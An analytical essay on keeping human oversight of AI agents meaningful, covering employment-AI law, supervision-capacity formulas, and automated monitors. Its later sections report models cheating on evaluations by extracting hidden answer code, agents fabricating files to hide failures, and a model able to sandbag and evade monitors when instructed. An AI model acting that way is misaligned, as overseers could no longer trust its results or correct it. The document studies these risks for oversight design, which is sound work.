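National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that analyses timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't discipline her based on that output. Someone who only checked the software's arithmetic would have confirmed the absences without learning about the leave.

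That article says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The other gives 1 July, as does CDF Labor Law (2026), which was written before the governor signed the law.

SB 947 doesn't apply to hiring, so it wouldn't cover the owner's overnight screening. A 2025 bill would have covered more employment decisions, but Newsom vetoed it. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even innocuous tools, and that he first wanted to see how well the privacy agency's rules worked.

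### Friday night's applications

The table shows how these laws would apply to three ways of handling the 180 rejections, assuming that the AI Act's duties are already in force and that the California firm is large enough to be covered. The entries are interpretations of the laws' texts, since no court has ruled on a case like this.

| | Agent sends them overnight | Owner approves them all in half an hour | Owner reads the applications before deciding |
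|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Hard to defend, since nobody could stop a wrongful rejection | Doubtful, since oversight must be effective | Probably enough, if the agent could do no other harm overnight |
| GDPR | Solely automated, so lawful only under an exception | Probably still solely automated | Her decision, unless she mostly follows the scores |
| UK law | Lawful with safeguards, if it uses no sensitive data | Probably the same as sending them overnight | Her decision, if her involvement is meaningful |
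| California's privacy rules | Notice needed, plus an opt-out or an exception such as an appeal | Probably the same as sending them overnight | Outside the rules, if she meets the three conditions |

Reviewing 180 rejections in half an hour gives the owner ten seconds for each. In that time she could read a score and a one-line reason, such as "four-year gap in employment", but she probably wouldn't find out that the applicant had been caring for his father. Reading all 180 applications at three minutes each would take nine hours.

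Checking a sample to save time works less well here than with the supplier accounts, because each applicant has a separate right under Article 22. If she reads 40 of the rejected applications and finds them all rightly rejected, she learns something about the agent, but software alone has still decided about the other 140.

The owner might do better to have the agent extract facts without scoring anyone. It could list each applicant's qualifications, experience and explanation for any gaps, and she could then decide who to interview. Reading the 200 summaries at one minute each would take her three hours and 20 minutes. She would need to open the original application whenever a summary was unclear, and she should check some of the other applications to see what the agent leaves out.

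The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act suggest that software which presents facts without evaluating anyone may fall outside the high-risk class. If the agent also recommended people or sorted them by suitability, it would be in that class.

### Can a legal duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and experiments on long watches and routine approvals give this some support. The second flaw follows from the first. Officials who believe a person will catch the errors may adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm that they would otherwise have rejected. When it harms someone, they can blame the employee who was supposed to oversee it.

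Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the agency's case. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, similarly criticizes Article 14, but goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence that oversight works. People in several experiments caught a good share of an agent's errors, though seldom enough to be relied on.

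The AI Act doesn't depend on oversight alone, which partly answers Green's objection. Providers must also manage risks, use suitable data and meet standards of accuracy and robustness, among other requirements listed in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Governance specialists interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also said that oversight isn't meant to be a catchall. But Article 14(2) calls for oversight particularly where risks persist despite the other requirements, and people may be worst at spotting those risks.

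The Commission's position on classification is a better answer. A provider can't make a recruitment tool low-risk by adding a person, so it can't use that person as an excuse to skip the other safeguards. Under Article 22 and California's privacy rules, however, a firm can escape some of its duties by showing that a person took part, which is the incentive that worries Green. The courts weaken that incentive by requiring more than a symbolic act, but they don't remove it.

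Green's evidence also counts less against the right to human intervention than against oversight in general. The bookkeeper who cared for his father can explain the gap in his career, so the reviewer doesn't have to spot the problem herself, only listen and be willing to change the decision. But the right helps only people who know that software rejected them and are prepared to object, and many won't bother for a job they assume has gone to someone else.

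Regulators could also adopt part of Green's proposal by treating "effectively" in Article 14 as something a firm has to demonstrate. The owner could test her review by asking a colleague to put ten strong applications among the agent's rejections, with scores as low as the rest, and counting how many she finds on Saturday morning. If she finds only two, she needs a different process, even if she has signed off every rejection.

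## Can human oversight stay meaningful as agents become more capable?

If the owner finds only two of the ten strong applicants, she can redesign her review to suit the agent she has now. A more capable agent may need a different review because it may work faster, take on longer jobs, make fewer mistakes and reveal less of its reasoning, and she may run many copies of it at once.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

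Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues define two quantities in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long she then needs to get it working at its best again. The largest number of robots she can manage, which they call fan-out, is:

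FO = NT/IT + 1

NT/IT is the number of other robots the operator can attend to while ignoring the first one, and the 1 counts the first robot. If an agent can work for 45 minutes before it needs a 5-minute review, its owner can supervise 45/5 + 1 = 10 agents. She reviews all ten in 50 minutes, and each agent works alone for 45 of those minutes.

| Time the agent can work alone | Time each review takes | Agents one person can supervise |
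|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 |
| 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 2 |
| 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 1 |
| 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 |

Longer reviews quickly reduce the number of agents the owner can supervise. If agents can work alone for twice as long but each review also takes twice as long, she can't supervise any more of them. In the last row, the agent does the same 45 minutes of work in 15, so she can supervise only four agents instead of ten. She still completes 12 reviews an hour, so she checks the same amount of work.

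The formula gives an upper limit for identical robots that work independently, and people usually manage fewer. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. They expected the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. They also found that neglect times measured in advance were too high, because people saw trouble coming and redirected a robot early, or didn't trust it to sort out small problems. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) also found that the two most common models overestimate how many robots people can handle.

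*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in Olsen and Wood's simulations. But those robots stopped when they hit an obstacle, so anyone could see which one needed help. An agent that has paid the wrong account carries on as usual, so its owner has to decide how long to leave it unchecked based on the harm it could do. If she has 30 minutes to stop a wrong payment and needs five of them to call the bank, she has to find the mistake within 25. When each review takes five minutes, she can leave an agent alone for at most 20. She can review four others in that time, so she can oversee at most five agents.

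### Can a reviewer judge days of work?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

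Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for 16 hours. It also doesn't mean that anyone can safely delegate 16-hour tasks. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the measure points out that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, particularly if mistakes have serious consequences and the results are hard to check. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. The note gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating software by sight, as a computer-use agent does, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

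Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected such attempts more often than in any other public model tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A reviewer who saw only the model's final answer would have thought the work was excellent.

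What matters to a reviewer is how much of this work she can check. Suppose an agent works v times as fast as a person, and a review takes a share r of the time a person would have needed for the task. If a person needs H hours, the agent can work alone for H/v hours and the review takes r·H hours, so:

FO = (H/v)/(r·H) + 1 = 1/(r·v) + 1

The length of the tasks doesn't change how many agents a person can supervise if review time grows in proportion. If agents work four times as fast as their owner and reviewing a task takes a tenth of the time she would need to do it, she can supervise three agents, whether the tasks would take her two hours or two days. If reviewing takes half as long as doing the task herself, she can supervise only one.

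Longer tasks are therefore a problem for oversight mainly if they raise r, and there are reasons to expect that they will. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems, and those problems make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed, which a reviewer who arrives at the end does not. The January note also predicts that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human work.

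But r can also be very small. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof in far less time than anyone needed to find it. The owner can compare a month of payments with the bank statement without following how the agent made them. She would find it much harder to check a report that the agent spent two days preparing on whether to change suppliers, because a plausible recommendation may depend on a bad assumption made in the first hour.

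METR's newer tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported evidence from METR's latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models kept improving on work that a computer could check but remained weaker where success depended on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

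This is mildly reassuring, because people could still judge the work that was hardest to score automatically. But METR's staff are experts in evaluation, and a design that is nearly good enough will be harder to reject than a useless one. The commentator Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's measurements greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can do. If he is right, reviewers have more time to prepare for very long tasks than the forecasts suggest.

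### What happens when errors become rare?

A more capable agent should make fewer errors, and people who rarely see an error tend to miss more of them. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the share of errors that its reviewer misses rises from 50% to 80%:

| In 10,000 actions | Earlier agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 2 |
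| Errors that get through | 50 (0.5%) | 8 (0.08%) |
| Review time per error caught, at 30 seconds an action | 1.7 hours | 42 hours |

The reviewer now misses a much larger share of the errors, yet fewer than a sixth as many get through. Even if she caught nothing, only ten would get through, compared with 50 before. A miss rate of 50% can at most double, so any agent that makes less than half as many errors leaves fewer undetected.

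The firm is still worse off if the average undetected error becomes more than 6.25 times as harmful. That could happen if the owner trusts the better agent with larger payments, or if the agent stops making small mistakes but still makes the serious ones. And if she gives the new agent ten times as much work, 80 errors get through instead of 50.

Reviewing is also less likely to be worth the effort when errors are rare. At $40 an hour, catching one error costs about $67 with the earlier agent and about $1,670 with the newer one. She would be right to stop reading every spreadsheet entry, where an error costs $60, but not to stop checking a type of payment where an error could cost her $20,000.

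All this assumes that the agent's errors don't depend on where the reviewer looks. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. An agent that could predict which work a reviewer won't inspect might confine its failures to that work, and a low rate of detected errors would then be weak evidence of a low true rate.

### What if the agent's reasoning becomes harder to read?

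Many models write out their reasoning before they act. People and automated monitors can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to break a rule. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It is better able to control what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information.

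OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade its monitors by pushing the model to do so. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to commit certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text.

These tests show what the model can do under instruction, so they don't show that it evades monitors in normal use. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning it more reliably does what its developers and users want. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if monitors look for misbehaviour in the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there could also receive fewer flags. OpenAI doesn't dismiss the trend because of the better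 results, and it calls for ways of auditing models that don't rely on the chain of thought.

Gizmodo reports that several of the company's researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had already co-written a paper in 2025 that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Astra also uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They didn't necessarily blame the design for Astra's lower monitorability.

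OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), so the September results may not describe OpenAI's newest model.

For most of the supplier accounts, the owner doesn't need the agent's reasoning, because she can compare an email address with the supplier's request. Reasoning matters more when the same action could be innocent or harmful. An agent that deletes an old log may be freeing up space or hiding a mistake, and she can't tell which from a record of the deletion alone.

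### Redesigning the overseer's job

Mitchell and colleagues respond to these pressures by trying to make people better overseers. They argue that present designs make them worse, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to software that users have to supervise all day.

Their most original argument is that training can weaken oversight. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate models. If a tired overseer approves a confident summary without checking it, the developer counts the approval as success. Even if nobody intends it, training then favours summaries that are easy to approve, which gives the next overseer less reason to look closely.

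Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and the evidence for lasting damage to overseers is still limited. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing essays is a different task from checking an agent's payments. Lasting damage also isn't needed to explain the poor results in experiments, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even early in a session.

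Their remedies are sensible even if overseers don't deteriorate over the years. Some match what helps people on any long watch: breaks, planted errors and regularly doing part of the work by hand. Others include:

- having the overseer record her own answer before she sees the agent's;
- asking her at important moments what assumption her approval rests on;
- sharing long watches among several people;
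- choosing an overseer who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved.

Organisations could also track warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. They prefer combining several remedies, partly because breaks, planted errors and later audits still work when the overseer's judgement is failing.

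They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They doubt, too, that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The first point is persuasive, but the second round of Dissanayake and colleagues' study suggests that people can learn when they find out what they missed. Planted errors would give supervisors of real agents that kind of feedback.

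The remedies take time, however. If recording her own answer and explaining her approvals doubles each review from 5 to 10 minutes, the owner can supervise five agents instead of ten. A large company could hire more overseers. In a small firm, the owner is both the overseer and the person who benefits, so she can't separate the two roles.

### Leaving live checks to software

AI companies increasingly leave the job of watching agents to automated monitors. OpenAI now runs one on all the tool-based work Astra does for outside users, although it says this takes significant computing power. People still approve plans, handle cases the monitor refers to them, and audit finished work.

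The best argument for this arrangement is that software can check every action at the agent's speed and doesn't get bored. Claude Code's automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did. METR looks for cheating in a similar way. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs among the roughly one thousand in an evaluation. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score.

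A monitor also lets one person supervise more agents. If it refers a case from each agent once every eight hours and each case takes 15 minutes, the formula gives 480/15 + 1 = 33 agents. But problems don't arrive at regular intervals. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts come at once or how long a robot waits. If alerts came at random and the operator was busy 30.8% of the time, about three alerts in ten would come while the operator was dealing with another robot. With 33 agents, the owner would have no spare time, so the queue would keep growing. The monitor therefore has to pause any agent that is waiting for her.

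She would also get only the hardest cases and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, would have to catch up before she could deal with them. OpenAI's tests also suggest that monitors that depend on a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That task is very different from bookkeeping, but the result is a reason not to assume that a monitor can judge a recommendation as well as it recognises a dangerous command.

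### Limiting what agents may do

The owner could instead limit the damage the agent can do, since she and the monitor will both miss things. Anthropic, for example, forbids Claude in Chrome to make purchases. A spending limit works however fast the agent is, and the owner doesn't have to understand the agent's reasoning. Limits also become more attractive as errors get rarer, because they don't depend on anyone staying alert for an error that happens once a year.

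Limiting what an agent may do also stops it from doing useful work. If it may never pay a supplier, the owner has to make every payment herself, including the 999 in a thousand that the agent would have got right. A limit can also fail to prevent the error that matters, and a more capable agent may find more ways around it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Some proposals would limit developers too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, according to Fortune. The argument is that without such a standard, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable could lose ground to one that doesn't.

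These three approaches overlap a good deal. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgement, and limits on what an agent may do without approval, since both save the overseer's attention for decisions that need it. The main disagreement is over whether a person must be able to follow the agent's work as it happens. Mitchell and colleagues think so, because they don't trust a review of the output to find an agent's errors. The argument for monitors is that people have mostly failed at live checking. The experiments support using monitors for recognisable dangers, such as destructive commands, but provide much less evidence about mistakes that only someone who knows the firm would notice.

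### Does supervising a monitor count as human oversight?

An owner who only supervises the monitoring software, and never looks at ordinary actions herself, may no longer be overseeing the agent. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for oversight require her to have the power to change what happens and enough knowledge to use it well. She has the power if she can stop the agents, change what the monitor blocks and reverse its decisions. It is harder for her to have enough knowledge, because the monitor can't refer errors to her that it failed to notice.

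A reviewer who checks only the flagged cases learns how often the monitor raises a false alarm, but nothing about what it misses. Checking a random sample of the allowed actions can reveal missed errors, but it works badly when errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in 10,000 actions and the monitor stops nine. A reviewer who examines 300 of the allowed actions at random has about a 3% chance of finding the tenth, even if she recognises every error she sees.

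She can get better evidence by planting errors. If she puts 100 known errors through the monitor and it stops 90, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. She has to include the errors she worries about, such as a price list addressed to the wrong supplier, and repeat the test whenever the agent or the monitor changes. The test doesn't cover errors she hasn't thought of, so she still needs supplier complaints and occasional full audits to find those.

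If the owner has that evidence and the power to act on it, she is exercising human oversight of the whole system, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Without the evidence, she is only trusting a second machine to watch the first. Even good systemic oversight doesn't mean that a person has considered each decision, and some decisions require that. For example, a rejected applicant with a right to human intervention needs a person to read his case, however well the owner has tested her monitor.
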